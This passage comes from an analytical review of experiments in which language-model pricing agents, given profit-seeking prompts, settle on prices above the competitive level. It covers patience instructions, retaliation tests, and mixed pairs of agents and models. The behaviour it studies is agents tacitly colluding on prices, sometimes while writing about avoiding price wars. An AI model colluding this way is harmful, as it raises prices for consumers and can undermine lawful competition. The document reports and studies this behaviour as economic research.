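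The price-war sentences also can't account for much of the high prices by themselves. They appear in fewer than one plan in 100 and raise the price by about 0.04, so they directly add well under 0.001 to the average price, whereas even the P2 agents charged about 0.2 more than the competitive price. A higher price in one period may lead to higher prices later, but each implantation measured only a single price, early in the run. Fear of price wars could explain the main result only if it affected plans that never mention them. Such language is also only loosely linked to high prices. Under P3, the variant of P2 that favours earlier profit, agents wrote about price wars more often than under P2 but charged almost the same prices.

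### Do prices that move together show a threat?

The plans can show at most what an agent expects its rival to do. To see how agents reacted to each other in practice, Fish and colleagues fitted a regression to the prices in periods 101 to 300:

$$p_t = k + g\,p_{t-1} + h\,r_{t-1} + \text{error}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the agent's price in period $t$, $r_{t-1}$ is its rival's price one period earlier, and $k$ is a constant that differs for each firm in each run. $h$ measures how strongly the agent follows its rival's last price, and $g$ measures how much of the agent's own last price carries over. The first two rows of the table give the estimates of $h$ and $g$. The other rows show what these estimates imply if a rival cuts its price by one unit for one period and then restores it.

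| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the rival's last price ($h$) | 0.103 | 0.022 |
| Persistence of own price ($g$) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Change in own price, one period after the cut | −0.103 | −0.022 |
| Two periods after | −0.050 | −0.006 |
| Three periods after | −0.024 | −0.002 |
| Sum over all later periods | −0.200 | −0.031 |

Fish and colleagues interpret these numbers as a reward-punishment scheme whose effects fade over several periods. The reaction is stronger and lasts longer under P1, the prefix with the higher prices.

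A punishment this mild would not deter a rational seller. Suppose two P1 firms charge the joint-monopoly price and one cuts to 1.66 for a single period, which earns it an extra 7.42. According to the regression, its rival would then lower its price by less than 0.03, and by even less after that. This would cost the first firm about 2.6 in total, so the cut would be profitable however patient the firm was. The firm could even stay at 1.66 permanently and earn 39.2 per period instead of 33.75. These figures assume that agents react in proportion to the size of the cut. They might react much more harshly to a large cut, but the regression provides no evidence that they do.

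The difference between the prefixes is also uncertain. The difference between 0.103 and 0.022 is about 1.7 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Garra ran the same regression on DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the opposite order, with a response of 0.077 under P1 and 0.165 under P2, a difference that is also about 1.7 standard errors. P1 led to higher prices in both studies, so a steeper punishment scheme is unlikely to be the general reason for the higher prices.

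Even a seller with no intention of punishing its rival would follow the rival's price. If the rival drops from 1.92 to 1.47, the seller's most profitable price for that period drops from 1.66 to 1.47, or about 0.42 for each unit of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, put the figure at 0.29 to 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. Both estimates for GPT-4 are well below this range, so its agents reacted less to their rivals than a seller that cared only about the current period would have.

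Tran and Yu also tested the regression itself. They repeated the experiment with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from OpenAI, and told the agents to consider only current profit. Such agents gain nothing by punishing a rival, yet the estimated response to the rival's last price was 0.21, twice the P1 figure. The regression can also miss retaliation. Tran and Yu trained pairs of small models that charge twice their cost in nearly every period. Some of these pairs retaliate against a price cut and others ignore it, but prices vary too little for a regression to distinguish them.

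### Forcing a price cut

To find out whether an agent would punish a price cut, a researcher has to force one. Calvano and colleagues did this with their Q-learning programs. It is harder with language models, because their prices vary randomly between runs even when nobody interferes. Tran and Yu therefore copy a market partway through a run, including both agents' records and notes. In the copy, they force one firm to cut its price for one period, for example by 10 per cent. Both versions then continue with the same random draws, as far as the model's supplier allows, so a lasting difference in the other firm's price should be a reaction to the cut. They count the reaction as punishment only if it is stronger than that of a seller maximising current profit and the cut does not raise the profit of the firm that made it.

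Of the nine models tested in the pricing game without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. With the P1 prefix, it lowered its price by 1.01 for each unit of a forced 10 per cent cut, compared with 0.37 for a seller maximising current profit. Yet only two of its eight runs reached cartel-like prices, so retaliation did not reliably lead to high prices.

The results also show that what a model writes is weak evidence of what it will do. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and did retaliate. Open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of responses, but none retaliated.

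Agents also sometimes charged high prices without punishing price cuts. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, charged about 2.31 on average, well above the joint-monopoly price, even though a price cut was profitable and its rival hardly reacted to one. When Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, the average fell to the equivalent of about 1.92. Changing the currency unit makes no economic difference, so at least part of the high price came from how the model handled numbers rather than from a strategy towards its rival.

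Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so nobody knows whether the agents in the main experiment would have punished a forced price cut. Even a positive result would leave some doubt. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), a paper on Q-learning, describes Epivent and Lambin's finding that Q-learning programs start price wars after a rival raises its price as well as after a cut. A price war after an increase is hard to explain as a way to enforce a cartel. The paper also cites work showing that, even when neither seller uses a reward-punishment strategy, a rival's price can fall and recover after a cut, and the cut can lose money. A complete test would have to try every possible departure from the usual prices. This is already impractical with the 15 prices in the Q-learning experiments, and a language model has many more options because it can choose any price to the cent.

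### Caution and too little searching

Few plans mention price wars, so Fish and colleagues also examined the others. They grouped the 88,419 sentences into 20 clusters with similar embeddings and had another model, GPT-4o, summarise each cluster in four words. They then compared how often sentences from each cluster appeared under the two prefixes.

P1 agents generally wrote more about holding prices steady and reacting to the rival, while P2 agents wrote more about exploring and undercutting. The cluster most typical of P1 is "Maintain pricing within profitable range", and the one most typical of P2 is "Continue undercutting competitor's price". P2 agents also planned to explore higher prices. One cluster consists of plans to charge slightly too much now and then, and 16 of the 20 sentences the paper prints from it come from P2 agents. Garra found a similar division with DeepSeek-V3.1, where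 the cluster most typical of P1 was almost nine times as common under P1 as under P2 and contained language about cooperative pricing and stability.

These clusters are a rough guide, because embeddings reflect more than strategy. In one cluster about keeping to a price range, the ten most central sentences all mention prices between $14 and $22.50, which would be far too high in any market except those at the ×10 currency scale. These sentences seem to be grouped as much by currency scale as by the advice they give.

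Some sentences read like general business advice that has little to do with the task. A cluster that leans strongly towards P1 is about reducing production costs, although the cost is fixed and the agent can only set a price. One agent planned to "coordinate with the production team", which does not exist. Another aimed to avoid price cuts that might "hurt industry profits", although its instructions mentioned only the user's profit. GPT-4 presumably learned such phrases from text about real companies, and it may have learned its caution about price wars the same way. Fish and colleagues leave the origin of that caution open, because researchers cannot yet reliably trace a model's output to particular training documents.

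Human managers differ in a similar way. Han, Huffman and Liu found in a survey that managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with low cognitive skills preferred to undercut and overestimated how much it would earn them. A model trained on advice from both kinds of manager could adopt either strategy, depending on the prompt. P1's warning against undermining profitability may simply lead the model to choose the more cautious strategy of keeping prices high.

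This kind of caution would also explain why some P1 agents charged more than the joint-monopoly price, which is hard to explain as a calculated response to a threat. One P1 agent planned to stay at about $2.30. If its rival charged the same, either could have roughly doubled its profit for a single period, to 50.7, by cutting its price to $1.76. Under grim trigger, two firms would need a discount factor of at least 0.92 to keep prices at that level, compared with 0.39 at the joint-monopoly price. It seems more likely that such agents had stopped trying much lower prices.

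The evidence therefore favours a general reluctance to lower prices, which P1 encourages and P2 weakens. Fear of price wars is probably part of this reluctance, since sentences about price wars can raise an agent's price, but the experiments do not separate that fear from habitual caution or a failure to try other prices. Testing a prefix that combines P1 with P2's invitation to explore, but omits the reminder about undercutting, would help show how much of the difference between P1 and P2 comes from trying other prices. The GPT-4 agents may also retaliate against price cuts, but direct evidence of this would require forcing one agent to cut its price.

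## Can an instruction make a pricing agent patient or short-sighted?

Prefixes P1 and P2 both set the goal of long-run profit, so comparing them cannot test the effect of patience. The comparison does show that this goal is not enough to keep prices high. In Garra's tests of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, 76 per cent of the P1 runs ended above the competitive price, but only 29 per cent of the P2 runs did.

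Bichler and colleagues found something similar with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO certainly has a long-run goal, because it adjusts its behaviour to increase total reward over many periods. In a market with identical products, it moved towards the competitive price in five of its seven pairings with itself and other learning algorithms. They conclude that a long-run objective makes collusive strategies feasible but does not by itself generate high prices. The folk theorem implies the same for rational sellers.

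Keppo and colleagues used a number to try to change how much weight agents give to later profit, and it had a very large effect on prices. Fish and colleagues tried to do the same with a sentence, which had almost no effect on prices.

### A discount factor in the prompt

Keppo and colleagues used the standard two-firm market and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek made it by transferring the reasoning ability of its R1 model to an existing Qwen model. Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to maximise discounted profit, along with the seller's marginal cost and discount factor, $\delta$. The agent also received its latest pricing strategy and up to 100 periods of market history, much as the GPT-4 agents did. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 consecutive periods, or at period 1,000.

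In ten runs with $\delta=0.95$ for both agents, prices averaged 1.80, which is 22 per cent above the competitive level. In ten runs with $\delta=0$, they averaged 1.47, which is the competitive price. The standard deviations across runs were only 0.027 and 0.012, so ten runs are plenty to establish a gap of 0.33. The researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini, a closed model that OpenAI released in 2025, using five runs per condition. Prices averaged 2.31 at $\delta=0.95$ and 1.05 at $\delta=0$, a gap almost four times as wide.

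These prompts clearly affect prices, but it is less clear that the discount factor alone is responsible. Keppo and colleagues describe the short-sighted agents as having a discount factor of 0, but they also write that these agents were instructed to maximise only immediate profit. If the wording of the goal changed along with the number, the wording may have caused much of the effect, since "maximise immediate profit" is a much plainer request than "$\delta=0$".

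The paper also states that outcomes vary monotonically with the discount factor, meaning that prices never fall when $\delta$ rises. Its data cannot establish this because they include only two values of $\delta$ and so don't show what happens between them. The experiments covered three combinations (both agents at 0.95, both at 0, and one of each), and the appendices contain no runs at any other value.

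The theory makes its most distinctive predictions at the missing values of $\delta$. Under grim trigger, two firms in this market can sustain a price of at most about 1.60 at $\delta=0.1$, 1.73 at 0.2 and 1.84 at 0.3. From 0.39 upwards they can sustain the joint-monopoly price, so the theory does not require the price to fall as $\delta$ drops from 0.95 to 0.6. Such a fall would not rule out patience, though, since the profits of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs also fell over that range.

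The experiment also has no condition in which the prompt mentions neither the discount factor nor time. Agents charge more at $\delta=0.95$ than at $\delta=0$, but without that baseline, the results don't show whether a firm could make its agent more collusive by telling it to value future profits. If language models behave patiently by default, an instruction about time may be able to lower prices but not raise them.

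### A preference for earlier profit

At Joseph Harrington's suggestion, Fish and colleagues tested a milder instruction, which told the agents to discount the future. They wanted to know whether it would lower the prices that remained high even under P2. Economic theory predicts that perfectly rational sellers collude less when they discount the future, and the researchers cite Harrington's 1989 paper on collusion among firms with different discount factors.

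The third prefix, P3, replaces P2's sentence about long-run profit with an instruction to maximise profit over many periods while recognising that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". It keeps P2's invitation to explore and its reminder about undercutting. The researchers ran 12 markets in March and April 2025 with P3 for both agents and compared them with the 21 P2 markets of the main experiment. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods, adjusted for the currency scale.

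| | P2 (21 runs) | P3 (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | 1.689 | 1.685 |
| Median price | 1.663 | 1.680 |
| Mean profit per firm | 28.62 | 28.25 |
| Median profit per firm | 28.36 | 28.94 |

The means are slightly lower under P3 and the medians slightly higher, so there is no sign of an effect in either direction. Fish and colleagues give no margin of error for the comparison, and a small change could easily go undetected in 12 runs. A fall to the competitive price would probably have shown up, because it would have lowered the average by about 0.2.

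The comparison is imperfect because the P2 runs are more than a year older. In the meantime, the researchers began sending the prefix in some experiments as a system prompt, a separate field for standing instructions. Their notes do not include the format they used for P3.

P3 did change what the agents wrote. Their plans under P3 contain 94 sentences that mention a price war, 91 of them closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. That is about 13 sentences per 1,000 plans, compared with fewer than 8 under P2. By the researchers' count, a P3 plan was 1.7 times as likely as a P2 plan to discuss price wars and 1.8 times as likely to express concern about them. It was also 1.2 times as likely as a P1 plan to do so, but that difference could be due to chance.

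Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, may have caused the model to "think" about it more. They compare this with the psychologist Daniel Wegner's ironic process theory, in which trying to suppress a thought can make it come to mind more often. On this account, the preference for earlier profit pushed prices down, the extra attention to the future pushed them up, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

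There are three reasons to doubt this. P2 also mentions the long run, so P3 did not introduce the subject. The two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly, since the mean prices differ by only 0.004. The extra sentences about price wars are also too rare to offset much by themselves. P3 added about five of them per 1,000 plans, and implanting such a sentence raised a P2 agent's price by only 0.058, so their direct effect on the average price would be about 0.0003.

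The reported p-value (below 0.001) also overstates the evidence for an increase in price-war language. The test treats every plan as independent, but plans from the same agent are not, and the 7,200 P3 plans come from only 24 agents. A simpler explanation for the unchanged prices is that a mild preference for earlier profit gave the agents no reason to change them.

### Why the two results are compatible

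Any seller with a discount factor below 1 prefers profit sooner to profit later, even a very patient one with $\delta=0.95$. P3 doesn't specify how impatient the agent should be.

In theory, a small amount of discounting makes no difference. Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.39 to hold the joint-monopoly price, and only about 0.17 to hold a price of 1.69, the P2 average. An agent that worked this out would have reason to give up that price only if it read P3 very severely, as an instruction to value the next period's profit at about a sixth of this period's or less. Keppo and colleagues compared a discount factor far above these thresholds with one below them, $\delta=0$. Both results are consistent with the theory, because prices should fall to the competitive level at $\delta=0$ but need not fall at all under P3.

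This is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because the two experiments also used different models and prompts, and P3 kept a reminder about undercutting that had already brought prices down. Perhaps the DeepSeek model would have reacted to P3, or GPT-4 would have ignored a discount factor. Giving both instructions to the same model would help settle this.

P3 is probably closer to what a firm would write. A manager might well tell an agent that early profit is better, but would be unlikely to tell it that tomorrow's profit is worthless. Even a manager who cares only about this quarter's results has about 90 daily prices to set, and a price war that began on the first day could reduce profit on most of those days.

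### A discount factor or a pricing style?

The agents in Keppo and colleagues' study may have used $\delta$ as a weight on later profit, or they may have taken it as a cue about what kind of seller to imitate, with 0.95 suggesting a cautious firm that keeps prices up and 0 suggesting an aggressive one. Either would explain why prices were higher at 0.95. But an agent that imitates a style might pass up profit it could easily have, which an agent maximising discounted profit should not do.

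The paper reports prices but not profits. We can calculate the profits from the standard demand function if we assume that both firms charged the average price, which should be roughly accurate because the runs ended when the two prices were within 5 per cent of each other. The last two columns show the price that would earn a firm the most in a single period if its rival charged the average, and the profit the firm would earn at that price.

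| Model and stated $\delta$ | Average price | Profit per firm | Best price for one period | Profit at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 0.95 | 1.80 | 32.7 | 1.61 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek, 0 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, 0.95 | 2.31 | 23.9 | 1.76 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, 0 | 1.05 | 2.3 | 1.33 | 7.9 |

The DeepSeek agents appear to apply a real discount factor. The short-sighted pairs consistently settled at a price of 1.47, where neither firm could earn more in the current period by changing its price, as $\delta=0$ requires. A vague preference for low prices probably wouldn't have produced that price so consistently. The patient pairs captured about 91 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, and each firm passed up a one-off gain of 3.7 from undercutting.

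The model might conceivably have learned 1.47 in training, since many published papers use these demand settings. Keppo and colleagues changed the settings in a preliminary test to guard against this, but they used the standard ones in the main experiment. Memorization is not a very likely explanation, because the prompt gave the agents the cost but not the other settings.

GPT-5-mini fits much less well. At $\delta=0$, each firm earned about 2.3 per period, roughly a tenth of the competitive profit. Either firm could have immediately more than tripled its profit by raising its price to 1.33, or nearly doubled it by raising its price to just 1.10. A seller that cares only about current profit would want to raise its price.

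A price of 1.05 is barely above cost, and textbook theory predicts that two firms selling identical products will price at cost. GPT-5-mini may have applied that result to a market where it doesn't hold. The model charged almost the same price, 1.04, when the prompt set $\delta$ at 0.95 but told it to avoid collusion, so perhaps both prompts brought up the same stereotype of a competitive seller.

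GPT-5-mini may still have taken $\delta=0$ literally. Testing an unfamiliar price may reduce profit now, and the information gained can raise profit only later, so a seller that values only current profit has no reason to experiment. Two such sellers might undercut each other down to 1.05 and never find out what a higher price would earn.

But that defence makes the patient pairs harder to explain, because at $\delta=0.95$ experiments are well worth their cost. At 2.31, each firm earned barely more than under competition, and almost 10 less than if both had lowered their price to 1.92. The threshold for sustaining 2.31 with grim trigger is $\delta=0.94$, just below the firms' 0.95, so the outcome does not strictly contradict the theory. But sellers pursuing profit would have no reason to choose 2.31 over 1.92, which is more profitable and easier to sustain.

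So GPT-5-mini priced too low for a short-sighted seller and too high for a patient one. That looks more like exaggerating a style than weighing later profit. The DeepSeek agents' written reasons don't show whether they weighed later profit either. One wrote that a discount factor of 0.95 "stresses future gains without engaging in a ruinous price war", which links patience to high prices but includes no calculation.

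However the agents interpret $\delta$, patience can support collusion only if they also consider how the rival will react. Bichler and colleagues used agents like those of Fish and colleagues, with a profit-oriented prompt, and varied what the agents could see. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the period-by-period record with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive level.

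Agents with full records and visible rival prices also discussed the rival in 96 to 99 per cent of their notes, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for agents that had only summaries and could not see its prices. Each variant had only five runs and the outcomes varied widely, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. Still, the variants that changed only the information kept the agents' goal the same, so a prompt that asks for long-run profit may lead to quite different prices depending on the data supplied with it.

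A market with a single seller would better test whether the discount factor changes an agent's patience or only its pricing style. With no rival to retaliate, a seller that knows its demand should charge about 1.80 whether its discount factor is 0 or 0.95. Keppo and colleagues ran this market only at 0.95, where the DeepSeek agent settled at 1.82. If the price fell at $\delta=0$, the lower discount factor would be acting as a cue to charge less. Researchers would need to give the agent a long market record in advance, because a short-sighted seller is reluctant to experiment and might otherwise charge a different price because it hadn't learned its demand.

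An instruction could also express the same discount factor in other ways. For example, at $\delta=0.95$, profit 14 periods away counts for about half as much as profit now. An agent that understands discounting should set the same price whichever description it receives.

### Stated horizons in other games

Researchers have also varied how much future rounds matter when language models play other repeated games. Many use a continuation probability, the chance that another round will follow. For a player who wants the highest expected total, this works like a discount factor, because a round with a 75 per cent chance of happening is worth 75 per cent as much as one that is sure to happen.

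*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tests an intermediate discount factor, which the pricing experiment does not. Its agents play a donation game, in which a player can give up some of their own payoff to give someone else a larger benefit, and they gossip about how others have behaved. The researchers stated discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, with five runs for each scenario. Cooperation rose with the discount factor for most models, especially those designed for step-by-step reasoning. This is good evidence that some language models can make sensible use of a stated discount factor. Another possible reason P3 had no effect, then, is that GPT-4 is not a reasoning model.

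In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two models reacted in opposite ways when the game became more likely to end after each round. Each player earns more in the current round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which the chance of the game ending after each round was 10, 25 or 75 per cent. As that chance rose from 10 to 25 per cent, Google's Gemini became less forgiving. After an opponent had exploited it, it returned to cooperation in 1.7 per cent of cases, down from 3.4 per cent. At 75 per cent, it defected every time. OpenAI's model became more forgiving between 10 and 25 per cent, which the paper treats as a violation of game theory.

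That judgement may be too harsh. With the usual payoffs in such tournaments (5, 3, 1 and 0 points), grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any continuation probability of at least 0.5, so a rational player could cooperate at either 0.9 or 0.75. The theory gives no reason to cooperate more as that probability falls, but it does not require less cooperation until it drops below 0.5. The same reasoning applies to P3.

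Other results are harder to reconcile with patience. *CoopEval* (2026) compares arrangements that might sustain cooperation between language models, including some that tell each player about its partner's past behaviour. These reputation arrangements worked better when the continuation probability was lower, although a shorter future should make a good reputation less valuable. The paper calls this pattern counterintuitive.

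*Coopshift* (2026) tested instructions about the future in seven games, using several checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). The researchers gave each checkpoint a scripted record of past play, or none, and asked for a single decision. One set of instructions stated that the game would end after the current round. The other gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, stated that the player's action would remain visible, and set long-run points as the goal. The researchers used 22 histories and collected 20 answers to each prompt. The same instructions raised cooperation in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on the game and the checkpoint.

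On average, the long-run instructions increased cooperation in a game about sharing a common resource and made little difference in one about contributing to a public good. They lowered claims in the traveller's dilemma, where two players each claim a sum of money. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it also gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty. This game resembles price competition more closely than the other two because each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, and both gain if claims stay high.

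The traveller's dilemma result counts against the expectation that a long-run instruction makes agents collude. But it comes from single decisions on scripted records, while two agents in a market have hundreds of periods to adapt to each other. The instructions also changed three things at once, so the effect of the long-run goal alone is unknown.

Results from human experiments are more consistent. *Coopshift* cites Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), who found that people with some experience of the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate more when each round is more likely to be followed by another. For pricing, Fish and colleagues cite Feinberg and Husted (1993), a laboratory study of duopolies in which discounting reduced collusion, as the theory predicts.

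An experimenter can make the future less valuable to a person by ending the game at random or paying less for later rounds. Participants then experience the consequences, which may be why experience matters in the prisoner's dilemma. A discount factor in a prompt has no such consequences. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the market worked the same way at $\delta=0$ and $\delta=0.95$, and both sets of agents saw the same kind of profit figures. An agent could learn from those figures how much a price cut earned in one period, but it could learn how much the next period was worth only from the prompt.

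## What happens when competing firms instruct or equip their agents differently?

A firm can write instructions for its own agent but not for its rival's. In most experiments so far, both agents had the same prompt, data and language model. Such tests cannot show whether a firm gains by making its agent patient, because the gain depends on what the rival's agent does. Keppo and colleagues focused on differences between firms, and they call collusion fragile because most of the differences they tried lowered prices.

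### One patient agent and one short-sighted agent

In ten runs, Keppo and colleagues paired a patient DeepSeek agent (discount factor 0.95) with a short-sighted one (discount factor 0). Their prices settled after 141 periods on average, at an average of 1.62, which is 10 per cent above the competitive price, compared with 22 per cent for two patient agents and roughly zero for two short-sighted ones. Five runs with GPT-5-mini produced the same ordering, with the mixed pair 36 per cent above the competitive price and the patient pair 57 per cent above.

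A seller with $\delta=0$ doesn't care about punishment, so the grim-trigger model predicts 1.47 for the mixed pair, the same as for two short-sighted sellers. One short-sighted agent did lower prices in the experiment, but the DeepSeek agents' prices stayed 15 cents above the prediction, which the model doesn't explain.

Higher prices can arise without threats. Suppose the short-sighted seller always picks the price that earns it the most right now, given its rival's last price. It charges 1.47 if the rival charged 1.47, but 1.55 if the rival charged 1.65. A patient seller can therefore raise both prices by keeping its own high, which economists call price leadership. Under the demand function, the best price for the patient seller to hold is about 1.63, to which the short-sighted seller responds with 1.54. The patient seller then earns 23.7 per period instead of the competitive 22.3.

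In one representative run reported by Keppo and colleagues, the patient agent charged 1.653 on average once prices had steadied, and the short-sighted agent charged 1.602. The patient agent's price is close to the leader's price in the calculation. The short-sighted agent charged about 5 cents more than its best response, but this reduced its profit by less than 1 per cent. So this pair could have reached its prices even if neither agent took retaliation into account, although the patient agent did write about "avoiding price wars with the opponent".

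### Which agent should a firm want?

Keppo and colleagues leave open how firms would choose their agents' objectives if they anticipated the effect on competition, but their prices allow a rough answer. The table shows a firm's profit per period for each combination of its own agent and its rival's. These profits are not reported results but are calculated from the demand function, using the two prices from the representative run for the mixed pair and the ten-run average prices for the other pairs.

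| | Rival's agent is patient | Rival's agent is short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent is patient | 32.7 | 26.4 |
| Own agent is short-sighted | 29.8 | 22.3 |

On these numbers, a firm earns more with a patient agent than with a short-sighted one, whichever kind its rival uses. It earns 2.9 more per period against a patient rival and 4.1 more against a short-sighted one. Two firms could therefore both choose patient agents and end up at a price of 1.80 without agreeing to do so or predicting each other's choice.

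The evidence for the mixed pair is weak because it comes from one run, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact prices. Prices in a settled run differ by at most 5 per cent. At an average price of 1.62, the widest gap would give the cheaper seller 30.3 and the more expensive one 25.1. The short-sighted agent would still earn less than 32.7 and the patient one more than 22.3, whichever was cheaper. The table excludes what the firms earned before prices settled.

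If the firm with the patient agent in the mixed pair switched to a short-sighted agent, its profit would fall from 26.4 to 22.3. A manager could easily think the patient agent is the worse one, because the firm earns 3.4 less per period than its rival.

The GPT-5-mini results lead to different advice. Two patient agents charged 2.31, which was so far above the joint-monopoly price that each firm earned only 23.9. In the mixed pair, the average price was 2.00. The paper does not give each agent's price, but if the two prices were within 5 per cent of each other, each firm would have earned between 28 and 38. A firm facing a patient rival would therefore do better with a short-sighted agent. Against a short-sighted rival, it would do much better with a patient agent, because two short-sighted agents earned only about 2.3 each. Each firm's best choice is the opposite of its rival's, so neither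 can choose well without knowing or guessing what the other will do.

The mixed GPT-5-mini pair charged less than the patient pair, which Keppo and colleagues interpret as weaker collusion. But the patient pair had priced above the joint-monopoly level, and the mixed pair's price was closer to it. The profit gain index was about 0.14 for the patient pair and about 0.96 for the mixed pair. By that measure, the mixed pair colluded far more successfully.

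### Leaders earn less than followers

Fish and colleagues also ran 21 markets in which one GPT-4 agent had prefix P1 and the other had P2. The two prefixes did not differ in their instructions about patience. Both agents charged supracompetitive prices and earned supracompetitive profits. The P1 agent charged more (p < 0.05), and the P2 agent earned more (p < 0.0001). P1 agents also charged less against a P2 agent than against another P1 agent (p < 0.001), so their prices depended on the rival's instructions as well as their own.

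A firm cannot choose a prefix from this ranking alone. If its rival uses P2, the firm needs to know whether a P1 agent would earn more than the 28.6 that a second P2 agent earns. Fish and colleagues plot the individual runs and report which agent earned more, but they do not give the average profits needed for this comparison.

The same pattern appears when firms use different language models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the standard market, using cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT-5-nano) and DeepSeek, and a shortened version of P1 as the prompt. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and some had all four models. Lee ran every combination 20 times for 200 periods.

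Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The particular models seemed to matter more. Markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers had an index of 0.73, compared with an average of 0.48 for Gemini-only and DeepSeek-only markets. With Claude in place of Gemini, the index was 0.33, compared with an average of 0.52 for Claude-only and DeepSeek-only markets. These contrasts are only suggestive because no individual mixing effect passes Lee's main significance test after correction for the number of comparisons. The best-supported effect is for markets with one copy of each model, where the index averaged only 0.02.

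Lee attributes the difference to opening prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run, higher than any other model's average, and then lowered its price. After about 30 periods, Gemini and Claude nearly stopped changing their prices, so prices in markets with a Gemini seller tended to settle at a higher level.

The DeepSeek sellers gained more than the Gemini sellers, however. In the markets they shared, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had a profit gain index of 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. Near the monopoly price, a seller that charges a few cents less than its rival is bound to earn more, but the persistence of the gap needs explaining. After period 30, a Gemini seller responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22 per cent of the time.

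Comparing these markets gives a rough idea of which model a firm should want. When all four sellers used DeepSeek, their index was 0.24, so two of them could have raised their profits by switching to Gemini, whose index in the mixed market was 0.59. If the other two had then switched as well, their index would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.72. Each firm would therefore prefer that its rivals be the ones to keep the price up. GPT-5-mini's figures imply the same incentive. With Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek agents, however, a firm does better with a patient agent even when its rival already has one.

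Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of firms chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs that used models from two different providers colluded about as much as pairs that used the same model.

### A larger model against a smaller one

Two firms may also buy models of different sizes. Keppo and colleagues paired their usual 32-billion-parameter agent with a 14-billion-parameter version, both with a discount factor of 0.95. Prices averaged 1.78, or 21 per cent above the competitive level, almost the same as with two large models. The mixed pair took an average of 458 periods to settle, compared with 195 for two large models.

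Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as the leader and the smaller one as the follower. They base this on one run in which the larger model changed its price less often and wrote about avoiding price wars 97 times in the first 344 periods. But the smaller model charged more over those periods, averaging 1.89 to the larger model's 1.82. Once the smaller model had settled between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger model moved to 1.75 and wrote that it was undercutting slightly to win customers.

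The larger model ended at a price of 1.75 and earned about 34.3 per period, while the smaller one ended at 1.80 and earned about 30.0. The smaller model was the leader in the sense that it held the price up while its rival profited more. The firm with the larger model also earned more than the 32.7 it would have earned against an equally large model, so it had no reason to want its rival to upgrade.

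### When only one agent sees its rival's prices

In another ten runs, Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's past prices from one of two patient agents. That agent saw only its own prices, sales and profits. The average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58, about 7 per cent above the competitive level. With GPT-5-mini, the pair with unequal data charged 2.09, 42 per cent above the competitive level.

The paper explains the fall with an extension of its grim-trigger model. Suppose a firm's rival detects a price cut with probability $\rho$, and punishment starts only if it does. The firm then resists cutting its price if

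$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{(\pi^D-\pi^C)+\rho\,(\pi^C-\pi^N)}.$$

When detection is certain ($\rho=1$), this equals the earlier threshold of 0.39 for the joint-monopoly price. If the rival detects only half of all cuts, the threshold rises to 0.56. The formula correctly implies that poor monitoring makes collusion harder, but the effect is too small to explain the experiment. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would not cut its price even if its rival detected only 4 per cent of cuts.

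The agent with less data should also have been able to detect most large price cuts by its rival, because demand in this market has no randomness. If both firms charge 1.92 and one makes its most profitable cut, the other's sales fall from 36.5 units to 21.7 while its own price stays the same. An agent that checked its sales figures could infer the cut without seeing the rival's price.

In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the two agents never established a high price that either could have cheated on, which suggests a simpler explanation than a failure to catch cheating. The agent with less data chose 1.60 in period 2, for lack of better information, and kept to about that price. The other agent tried 1.65, got no response, and later settled at 1.55.

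At those prices, the informed agent earns about 27.7 and the uninformed one 24.8. If both agents had full data, each would earn 32.7, so the informed firm would gain by giving its rival the missing prices, even though a firm that pays for better price data would normally want to keep it from competitors.

The less informed agent can end up as the one that undercuts. In their market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw its rival's prices with one that saw only summaries of its own results. The agent that saw prices could set a high price, and the other learned how far below it to go. The first agent would then sometimes cut its price briefly to win back customers, or return to the price ceiling. This pattern, which Bichler and colleagues call "anchor-and-harvest", can keep both sellers' prices above cost even though they never settle on a common price. The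 agents also differed in how they set prices, with the less informed one returning a set of probabilities for different prices, so the difference in information may not fully explain their roles.

### A rival that uses Q-learning

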